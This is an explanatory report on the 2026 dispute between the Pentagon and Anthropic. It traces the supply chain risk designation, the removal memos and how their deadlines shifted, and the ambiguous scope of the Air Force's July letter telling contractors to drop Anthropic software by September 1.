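# The US Air Force's July 2026 letter ordering contractors to remove Anthropic software

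## Why did the Pentagon want Anthropic's software removed?

In mid-July 2026 the US Air Force ordered many of the largest American military contractors to stop using products from Anthropic, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco, in their software for weapons and control systems. They had until September 1 to remove them. Within a month, the Air Force told the same contractors they could disregard the order for now. The main public source on both messages is a New York Times report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

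The Air Force was carrying out a decision made by its parent department. In early March, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or the Department of War in its own 2026 documents) had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its products removed from military systems. The decision arose from a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to nearly everything but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

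A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it allows the government to exclude them from its purchases. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) noted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* that federal law describes the danger as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system to disrupt it, degrade it or spy through it.

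Much military software reaches the Pentagon through chains of companies. A prime contractor contracts directly with the government and passes the government's requirements down to the subcontractors that work for it. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, but its Claude models also ran inside products that other companies sold to the military, so ending the agreement would not have removed Claude from those products.

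### Claude in the military

Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from huge datasets to produce text and code. With access to tools, it can carry out tasks with little supervision. US defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits described below. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that its uses included intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

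The military used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, as Axios reported in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). It also reportedly used Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran that began at the end of February, according to Fortune (2026).

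Claude stood out because it was available on classified networks. On February 24, Axios described it as the only model then in use in the military's classified systems. On the same day, Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, wrote more cautiously that it was "among the only" models available there, through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's AI platform. The accounts probably differ because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had won approval for classified settings that week, according to Connecticut Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026), though approval does not mean everyday use. Until about then, Claude had been the only model on those networks.

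Anthropic's direct contract was less unusual. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the government can end up paying far less than the maximum. Anthropic's contract was for two years.

The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had identified no potential supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were in force throughout that time.

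### The dispute over permitted uses

Those limits were part of Anthropic's usage policy, the terms customers accept when they use Claude. The military's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses such as the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Senior Pentagon officials told The New York Times that Anthropic had started with 25 pages of restrictions. The company gave up all but two.

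The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier limiting how the department could use its software, when the law already bound the department. At a meeting in February, Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon makes missiles but does not dictate how the military may use them against adversaries. He believed such decisions belong wholly to government officials. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'* quoted the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Parnell also said that the department had "no interest" in using AI for either of the two purposes Anthropic had refused.

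A Pentagon official also raised a practical concern, telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." In early December Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would prevent the Pentagon from using Claude to help stop hypersonic missiles in a hypothetical attack on the United States. People familiar with the administration's side said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called that "patently false" and said that every draft it had proposed would have permitted missile defense. The exchange clearly did lasting damage.

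The Maduro raid also contributed to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid, and a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. On weapons, Amodei's main concern was reliability. In the statement, he accepted partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical to national defense. But he said current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them and lacked the judgment of trained troops. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In an essay that January, Amodei had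 also expressed a fear that one person or a few people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else's cooperation.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and do this for the whole population. A promise to stay within the law therefore did little to reassure Anthropic, since some of the surveillance it feared was legal. The emails between Amodei and Michael also show a technical concern that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

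The missile comparison addresses only part of Anthropic's argument. It concerns who decides how a weapon is used, and Amodei conceded in the same statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It does not address the claim that the product is unfit for a particular job, which a missile maker might also make. By Hegseth's reasoning, though, the military would judge fitness too, and Anthropic would not leave that judgment to the military.

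The dispute was over contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. That weakens the claim that the company could halt an operation midway. It also explains why Anthropic held on to the clause, since without it the company would have had little to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude beyond whatever the model's training led it to refuse.

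### February 24 to March 9, 2026

Hegseth and Amodei met at the Pentagon on Tuesday, February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of work with the department and its partners, or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense.

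The second threat showed how much the Pentagon still wanted the product. "We need them and we need them now," a defense official told Axios before the meeting. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the two threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. He said the company could not "in good conscience accede" but would help with the changeover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. Anthropic also rejected the Pentagon's latest contract language, saying its legal wording would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will", as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*.

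At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out its products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

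Hegseth then posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. He went further than Trump by barring companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defense. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose so broad a ban. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the deal.

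The formal designation came a few days later. Hegseth made the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The Pentagon relied on two statutes: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law ("Section 3252"), and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On March 5, it announced that the designation was "effective immediately". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei interpreted the notice as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, a much narrower scope than in Hegseth's post. Some contractors had already begun to cut ties with Anthropic.

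Anthropic said on February 27 that the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. A group of former defense and national security officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to Congress that the label was meant to keep out companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow, and that applying it to a US firm over its contract terms was "a category error".

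*Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that Hegseth told Congress that restrictions on the use of Anthropic's products created national security risks, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon also argued at first that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the real aim had been to make a public example of a critic. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under FASCSA, finding that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of that law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On either account, Anthropic's refusal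 to accept "all lawful uses" set off the break, but it remains disputed how far the Pentagon acted to protect security and how far to punish the company.

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. It sued in federal district court in San Francisco over the posts and the Section 3252 designation, calling the government's actions "unprecedented and unlawful". It challenged the FASCSA designation in a petition to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where that law provides for review. Lawfare reported that the petition alleged violations of the First and Fifth Amendments and of administrative law. By the time Anthropic filed, the Pentagon's chief information officer had issued a memo ordering the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

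## What did the March 2026 directive require, and how did the deadline move?

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the removal order, a memo dated March 6, 2026. The department sent it to senior leaders on March 9, the day Anthropic filed its two cases. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* made the memo public within days, and a senior Pentagon official confirmed that it was genuine. The memo was two pages long, according to The Hill's *Military commanders given deadline to remove Anthropic products from systems* (2026).

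### The March memo

Davies wrote to senior Pentagon leadership, the commanders of the combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare) and the directors of defense agencies and field activities. Contractors were not among the addressees, who are listed in General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), a notice the drone manufacturer sent its suppliers about the order. "Senior Pentagon leadership" normally includes the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, so the Air Force secretary would have received the order.

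The March 2026 directive gave the Pentagon's leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It also required them to take the products off various lists and markets through which the department buys technology, presumably so that no office would buy Claude during the removal.

Davies wanted Anthropic's software removed from the most critical systems first. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) gave nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense as examples of priority missions, and CBS News also listed cyber warfare among the key systems affected. This does not establish that Claude was running inside nuclear weapons systems, since officials could have looked there first and found nothing. A person familiar with Claude's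 military uses told CBS News that the military mainly used it to sift through and summarize large numbers of intelligence reports.

Davies cited security as her reason, calling Anthropic's AI an "unacceptable supply chain risk" and warning that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". In the passages CBS News quoted, she did not identify a specific flaw in Claude, and her warning would apply to almost any software the military depends on.

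The order also applied to every contract with the "defense industrial base", the Pentagon's term for the businesses that supply it. Davies wanted the restriction written "into all current and future contracts". Contracting officers, who sign and amend contracts for the government, had 30 days to notify the companies, and the companies had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline.

The March directive was much milder for contractors than the total ban in Hegseth's post of February 27. Davies asked them to stop using Anthropic's products on work related to Pentagon contracts, and gave them about six months to do it. A company could keep using Claude for its civilian customers.

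Inside the Pentagon, however, Davies's order went further than the Section 3252 designation. That law concerns "covered systems", meaning national security systems such as those used for intelligence, command and control, or weapons. Davies ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, which would include an office assistant on an unclassified network.

### Exemptions

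The only way to keep using Claude after the deadline was to get an exemption from Davies. She would consider exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The part of the Pentagon requesting one also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.

Some of the systems she wanted cleared first could have met those conditions, since the military had relied on Claude alone on its classified networks. On March 17, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran. A commander could plausibly have argued that the work was critical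 and that no replacement was ready.

That argument became harder to make as the Pentagon installed other companies' models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael said troops using Maven, a Palantir system, liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was hardly a neutral judge, but a viable alternative was enough to rule out an exemption, even if it was no better than Anthropic's model.

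Only a Pentagon component could request an exemption, so a contractor that could not do without Claude would have needed its military customer to apply. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He saw the exemption as an admission that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. For example, they might be unable to tell whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic.

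Turner was probably right about the difficulty, but the exemption offered little help. Davies had written it for activities too important to interrupt, so a company would not have qualified just because it could not trace all its code.

### The April memo

Davies issued a second memo less than a month later. It did not become public until the summer, when reporters obtained a copy stamped "April 02 2026" for Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). They found the two memos almost word-for-word identical, with the key difference that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

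She again gave the department 180 days, counted from the new memo's date, which moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29. An official website for reporting compliance confirmed the later date.

A court order probably explains the change. On March 26, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and told the Pentagon to stop "issuing or maintaining any guidance" that implemented the designation or Hegseth's post. The March memo, which cited an unacceptable supply chain risk, looked very much like such guidance. The injunction took effect on April 2, the date of the second memo, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

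The government's account to the court supports this reading. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) summarized a status report listing the steps the government had taken to comply, including a memorandum that the Pentagon had issued to senior leadership on April 2. MLex did not name the memorandum's author, so it could have been a separate document, perhaps one that simply passed on the court's order. But the date and readership match those of Davies's memo.

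Mayrell (2026), in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*, wrote that, according to the same status report, the government had rescinded earlier guidance restricting Anthropic and restored access to its products. The March memo seems to fit that description, though Mayrell did not name it. The evidence therefore strongly suggests, but does not confirm, that the injunction led Davies to rewrite her order.

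The injunction had left the Pentagon free to change AI suppliers by lawful means, which helps explain why it could withdraw its guidance and then issue nearly the same order again. The government told the court that it would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers". Without the sentence about risk, Davies's order looked more like an ordinary decision to change suppliers. The second designation, under FASCSA, also remained in force, so the Pentagon still had a formal finding against Anthropic that this court had not blocked. Davies could perhaps have kept the sentence about risk and cited that law, but removing it was safer.

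Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Pentagon meant to give anyone more time. The extra 27 days may have been a side effect of reusing an earlier text with a new date.

The old wording continued to circulate among contractors. General Atomics' April notice to its suppliers still describes Anthropic's products as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The company may have written the notice before receiving the second memo, or may never have received that memo.

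### The deadlines

There were three dates by which Anthropic's products were supposed to be gone, and the Air Force's September 1 fell among them.

| Starting point | Time allowed | End date | Position of September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27, Hegseth's post | Six months | August 27 | 5 days after |
| March 6, March memo | 180 days | September 2 | 1 day before |
| April 2, April memo | 180 days | September 29 | 28 days before |

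Hegseth's six-month period, in the first row, applied to Anthropic's own service to the Pentagon and gave contractors no grace period. Contractors first received their own deadline in the March memo.

Sources differ by a day on the date of that memo. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) dates it March 5, as does the court's August ruling. CBS News obtained the memo and Reuters saw it, and both CBS and Alper's Reuters article give March 6. March 6 is probably right. If the March 5 date were correct, the original 180 days would have ended on September 1.

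The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the service's research arm, told its contractors on July 9 that it had set its deadline of September 1 ahead of the department-wide one "to allow for administrative processing time" and for any changes to contracts. Breaking Defense identified the department-wide deadline as September 29. The July letter to the major military contractors also used September 1, probably for the same reason. The date is probably not left over from the March memo, whose September 2 deadline had been out of date for more than three months when the letter was sent.

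### From the Pentagon to the contractors

The Air Force issued its own order on May 21. Breaking Defense, the only outlet known to have reported on it, described it as less than a page long and quoted its reference to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO", meaning Davies. The outlet said the order came a month and a half after her "initial memo". That fits the April memo, which came 49 days before the order, but not the March memo, which came 76 days before. The Air Force was therefore probably acting on the April memo, which did not call Anthropic a risk.

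AFRL sent its July 9 notice another 49 days later, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. A contractor that first heard of the requirement from that notice had 23 days to report its use of Anthropic products and 54 days to remove them. Some had heard earlier, since AFRL told companies that had already answered a previous notification to disregard this one.

The March memo called for a much faster start, giving contracting officers 30 days to notify companies. If Davies kept that rule in April, as the near-identical text suggests, the notices were due by May 2. The Air Force did not issue even its internal order until May 21.

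The Air Force gave no reason for the delay. Breaking Defense inferred from the dates that each level of the hierarchy needed time to draft a plan for carrying out the order. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, since a text of less than one page does not take seven weeks to write. Lawyers may have wanted to check what the Air Force could demand while one designation was blocked and the other was before an appeals court, though this is a guess.

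Some of the time was due to how military contracts work. Davies could give orders to the department's components, but a contractor's obligations are set by its contract, and a contracting officer has to handle any changes to it. The Air Force first had to pass the instruction to the offices that manage its contracts, which then had to notify the companies. Each prime contractor had to question its subcontractors, which might have to ask their own software suppliers.

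A prime contractor could not safely certify its own compliance until its subcontractors had replied, and the Air Force could not report to the Pentagon until the prime contractors had certified theirs. Each level therefore had a reason to set an earlier deadline than the level above it. AFRL set its deadline four weeks before the Pentagon's to allow for this, and wanted the first reports a month before that.

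On July 15, the law firm Mayer Brown's client bulletin *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) warned that agencies, and even different offices of the same agency, were sending contractors requests with different deadlines and scopes. Several prime contractors were writing their own forms based on what their government customer had sent them, so a subcontractor could receive a demand that did not match what the government had asked for.

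In an April notice, weeks before the Air Force issued its own order, General Atomics told its suppliers to review the memo and take whatever measures they needed to comply. The company added that the notice did not authorize them to depart from the terms of their existing orders.

The Pentagon needed most of the extended period for its own systems. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other companies' models. He said the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved months earlier, and the rest was on track to move by the end of the month. That schedule was in line with the April deadline. About a tenth of the Pentagon's classified work was therefore still on Anthropic's models nine days after the Air Force's original deadline for its contractors.

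## What did the July letter say, and whom and what did it cover?

Two news accounts describe what the Air Force told its contractors in July, and they do not quite match. Breaking Defense obtained the July 9 notice issued by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. An August New York Times article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, described a letter that reached many of the largest military contractors in mid-July. Both accounts give September 1 as the deadline for removing Anthropic's products. They appear to differ on which software the contractors had to remove and what would happen to a company that failed to do so. The letter does not appear to be public, and the two accounts may describe the same document.

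### The AFRL notice

AFRL wrote that it wanted to "formally notify" its contractors of a Pentagon-wide requirement for "the removal of all products and services provided by Anthropic". In the passages Breaking Defense quoted, AFRL gave no reason of its own for the removal.

Contractors had to find and report every use of Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. The phrase "anywhere in their systems" is the outlet's summary, and AFRL's own wording may have been narrower.

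AFRL's definition of what contractors had to remove covered products and services from "Anthropic, PBC" (PBC stands for public benefit corporation) and from its "subordinate, subsidiaries, or affiliated offices or entities". Because the definition was not limited to Claude or to paid products, it would cover a free software library published by Anthropic as well as a Claude subscription.

The words "provided by" were somewhat ambiguous. A contractor that got Claude through Palantir, for example, could have said that Palantir had provided it. Breaking Defense took the phrase to include applications that merely relied on Anthropic's products, even where the user could not easily tell. AFRL almost certainly meant the same, since the Pentagon's order would have achieved little if contractors could keep Claude by buying it from someone else.

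AFRL wrote that the early date would "ensure a smooth transition" and leave time for paperwork and contract changes. Those changes might include new terms on Anthropic, or a new price or schedule for a company that had lost a tool it was using.

AFRL must have contacted some contractors before July 9, since it excused companies that had already answered "a prior notification". The notice was probably meant to reach the rest. The exception probably did not allow the excused companies to keep Claude, since the earlier notification would still have applied to them.

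Breaking Defense reported no penalty for missing either date. Neither AFRL nor the Pentagon answered its request for comment before publication.

### The letter to the largest contractors

The Times called the mid-July letter a "stern warning". It reported that contractors had until September 1 to remove Anthropic's products from "all the software they use for weapons and control systems", and that a contractor that failed to comply would put all its business with the Pentagon at risk.

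Those are the reporters' words, since the article doesn't quote the letter. It does quote the later message that told contractors to stand by, and the reporters wrote that they had seen a copy of that message. They did not write that they had seen the July letter. They may have seen it anyway, since a person who showed them one could easily have shown them both, or they may have relied on someone's description.

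Later in the same article, the Times also wrote that the Air Force had told its contractors "to expunge all Anthropic code" and that the letter to Lockheed Martin had called for "Anthropic's expulsion from its systems". Neither phrase mentions weapons. Reporters vary their wording to avoid repetition, so the differences may not come from the letter.

The phrase about weapons and control systems is probably the closest of the three to the letter's terms. A reporter summarizing an order to remove everything would have little reason to add such a specific limit. But the reporters may have added it to tell general readers what kind of software military contractors make.

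The only Air Force wording that the Times quoted comes from the stand-by message, and it suggests yet another scope. That message concerned Anthropic products "that interface with the Department of the Air Force systems and networks". (The department includes the Space Force.) An accounting program that sends invoices to an Air Force website would fit that description despite having no connection to a weapon, while a tool for writing missile software on a sealed company network might not. If the July letter used the same terms, "weapons and control systems" is a poor summary of it. But officials may have changed the terms for the stand-by message, especially with lawyers involved.

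The reported threat was severe for a company like Lockheed, which earns most of its revenue from the Pentagon. But the Air Force is only one of Lockheed's military customers, and an Air Force office cannot cancel a Navy contract. If the warning did cover all of a company's Pentagon business, it must have rested on the Pentagon-wide ban. The reporters may instead have been describing what a contractor stood to lose in practice, and the letter could have been milder than their summary.

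### One document or two?

The two accounts agree on the removal date and roughly on when the Air Force wrote to its contractors, but on little else.

| | AFRL notice, per Breaking Defense | July letter, per the Times |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 9 | Mid-July |
| Sender | AFRL | The Air Force |
| Recipients | AFRL's contractors | Many of the biggest military contractors |
| Deadline to report use | August 1 | None mentioned |
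| Deadline to remove | September 1 | September 1 |
| Scope | All Anthropic products and services, anywhere in a contractor's systems | Software used for weapons and control systems; later in the article, all Anthropic code |
| Consequence of failing | None mentioned | All business with the Pentagon at risk |

The shared deadline is the best evidence that there was only one document. Breaking Defense described the September 1 deadline as specific to AFRL. If that is correct, a letter with the same deadline probably came from AFRL too.

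By August 16, when The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the article, the Air Force had already sent its second message, about a month after the first. The letter therefore probably went out no later than about July 16. It may have been sent a week after the AFRL notice, or it may have been the notice itself, since someone recalling a July 9 letter a month later might well place it in "mid-July".

The difference in sender is also weak evidence, because AFRL is part of the Air Force and the Times could have shortened the name. Breaking Defense did so in the headline of its story about the AFRL memo, "Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1."

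The difference in recipients is harder to explain. AFRL pays for research, while other Air Force offices buy the service's aircraft and missiles. AFRL's contractors include large weapons makers, but also universities and small technology firms, so few people would call the whole group the country's biggest military contractors. An office that buys weapons would also be more likely to set a deadline for software in weapons and control systems.

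The stand-by message is further evidence of a second document. The message covered products connected to the systems and networks of the whole Department of the Air Force, and the Times reported that it went to the same contractors as the letter. An order from the laboratory alone would hardly have needed such a broad reversal.

It would also have been normal for the Air Force to send more than one notice, since the law firm Mayer Brown reported at about the same time that agencies' requests varied. The firm, which did not name the agencies, had seen some offices ask only whether a contractor currently used Anthropic's products, while others wanted a detailed written statement that the products would be removed by a set date.

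The letter and the AFRL notice were probably separate documents that carried out the same Air Force instruction. The September 1 date in both could have come from guidance that both offices received. That guidance may have been the Air Force's May 21 order, but Breaking Defense reported no September date in it. The two offices could also have chosen September 1 separately, as a round date that left the Air Force four weeks to spare.

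The public evidence does not show whether there was one document or two, because the Times did not give the letter's exact date or say which office or official sent it. If there was only one, the largest contractors also had an August 1 reporting deadline, and the order covered far more than weapons. If there were two, a company with both research and weapons contracts could have received both, with the same deadline but different instructions about what to remove.

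### The recipients

The Times did not say how many contractors received the letter, and it named only Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter. A Lockheed spokesperson declined to comment directly on the letter but said, "We follow the president's and the Department of War's direction." The spokesperson also expected "minimal impacts" on the business, because Lockheed did not rely on any single large language model for any part of its work.

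Lockheed had used almost the same words in March, four months before the letter. O'Brien and Toropin reported then that the company promised to follow the direction of the president and the department, and that it expected "minimal impacts" because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor". The August statement was Lockheed's standing answer about the whole ban, so it doesn't show what the letter required.

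In March, Lockheed also said it would look to other providers of large language models. It is unclear whether Lockheed had finished replacing Claude by July. The letter is not evidence that Lockheed was still using Claude, because the Air Force sent it to many companies and may not have checked first which ones still used Anthropic's products.

No other company is known to have given its own account of the letter. The Times found contractors reluctant to discuss the ban and suggested they feared angering their biggest customer. They may also have seen little to gain from discussing an order the Air Force had just told them to set aside.

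The Pentagon began asking contractors about Claude before the ban. On February 25, the day after Hegseth met Amodei, it asked Boeing and Lockheed to assess their reliance on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A Lockheed spokesperson confirmed that the Pentagon had contacted the company about "a potential supply chain risk declaration". A source told Axios that the Pentagon planned to put similar questions to "all the traditional primes", the major companies that supply fighter jets and other weapons.

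Boeing's defense division replied that it had no active contracts with Anthropic. A Boeing executive told Axios that the company had once sought a partnership with Anthropic but the two could not agree, and that Anthropic had been "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry". The reply covered only direct contracts, so Boeing could still have had Claude inside another supplier's software, the kind of use AFRL later wanted its contractors to find.

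Boeing is a large Air Force supplier and may well have received the July letter, but no public report says so. The February inquiry does not establish that it did. That inquiry was a request for information from the Pentagon, made almost five months before the Air Force sent its letter, when no ban existed. Axios noted that the questions might have been brinkmanship, intended to make Anthropic give in before the Friday deadline.

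The same caution applies to General Atomics, whose April notice to suppliers was about the Pentagon memo and came before the Air Force's July letter.

If the Pentagon did question all the major contractors in February, it should have had a rough list of Claude users by the spring. AFRL still asked its contractors in July to search their systems and report what they found. Perhaps the Pentagon never finished the survey or did not share the results. Even a complete set of answers would have been out of date by July and would have covered few of AFRL's smaller contractors.

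### Weapons and control systems

A modern combat aircraft depends on several kinds of software. Flight-control software adjusts the wing and tail surfaces many times a second in response to the pilot's stick movements. Other programs combine radar and camera signals into one picture, calculate when to release a weapon and send the weapon its target's position. A guided missile has its own steering software. On the ground, crews use software to fly drones, plan missions and direct forces.

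The meaning of "control systems" is less certain. It probably refers to command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. Section 3252 covers both weapons and command and control, and the phrase in the Times may be a shortened version of that law's list. "Control systems" could also mean an aircraft's flight controls or the computers that run factory machinery.

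There is little sign that Claude ran inside weapons. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous system. She said it sat "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment. It had no connection to what the military calls effectors, so it could not issue a weapon command.

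Kahn was describing the military's use of Claude, and contractors may have used it differently. But if the companies had not built Claude into weapons either, an order limited to the software inside weapons would have required almost no removal. The Air Force presumably meant more than that. Engineers design, simulate and test weapons with many programs that never become part of them, and the reported phrase, software that contractors "use for" weapons and control systems, could include these programs.

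### How the wording changes the answer

Suppose an engineer at a large contractor uses a Claude-based coding assistant to write tests for an Air Force fighter's flight-control software. The assistant sends parts of the code to a Claude model in a data center and receives suggestions. The engineer checks the suggestions, keeps some and runs the tests. The company then loads the finished software onto the aircraft, which never connects to Claude.

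Colleagues use the same assistant on software for a civilian airliner and on a system for ordering spare parts, which the company is building under an Air Force contract. Whether each team could have kept the assistant depends on which description of the order is right.

| Wording of the order | Fighter software | Air Force parts-ordering system | Civilian airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software running inside weapons and control systems | Keep | Keep | Keep |
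| Software used for weapons and control systems, including tools | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Products used in work on Pentagon contracts | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Products that interface with Air Force systems and networks | Depends on the connection | Depends on the connection | Keep |
| All Anthropic code, or everything in the contractor's systems | Remove | Remove | Remove |

The third row follows The Hill's description of the March memo and is close to Anthropic's reading of the formal designation. Anthropic might have disputed some cases, since a company could argue that a tool for writing tests was not a "direct part" of what it delivered. The Pentagon would probably have disagreed, because the engineer was using the tool to do the contracted work.

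The phrase "all Anthropic code" is also ambiguous. It could mean only programs that Anthropic wrote, such as the assistant installed on the engineer's computer. But Breaking Defense wrote of removing "prohibited code and call-outs", and a call-out is an instruction in one program to send a request to another, in this case Claude. Even if the contractor's own staff wrote that instruction, they would have to remove it too, or the program would keep sending requests to a model it could no longer use.

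The phrase could also mean code that Claude had written. Uninstalling an assistant takes minutes, but removing its suggestions could require the fighter team to find every line the engineers had accepted, rewrite it and test the flight software again. Neither outlet reported that the Air Force had asked for this. AFRL's phrase, "products and services provided by Anthropic", fits the assistant much better than it fits code that an engineer had reviewed and made part of the contractor's own program.

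The last row is also a doubtful guide to what AFRL wanted from the airliner team. Hegseth's ban had long since narrowed to defense contracts, and the government had acknowledged in court that the designation still in force did not bar commercial use of Anthropic's products outside covered Pentagon work, according to Mayer Brown. AFRL most likely wanted contractors to search widely and remove any Anthropic software connected to their military work. But a contractor with only the notice to go by could reasonably have read it as a demand to remove everything.

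Most of the requests Mayer Brown described covered only Pentagon-related systems or work on Pentagon contracts, although some arguably went further than the contracts allowed. The firm advised contractors to sort their use of Anthropic's products into direct use on a contract, purely commercial use, and indirect use in business systems that supported federal work. Indirect uses are the hardest to classify. For example, a payroll program might use Claude to answer employees' questions and also record hours billed to the Air Force. The program would have no direct connection to weapons, but it would still be part of how the company carried out its contract.

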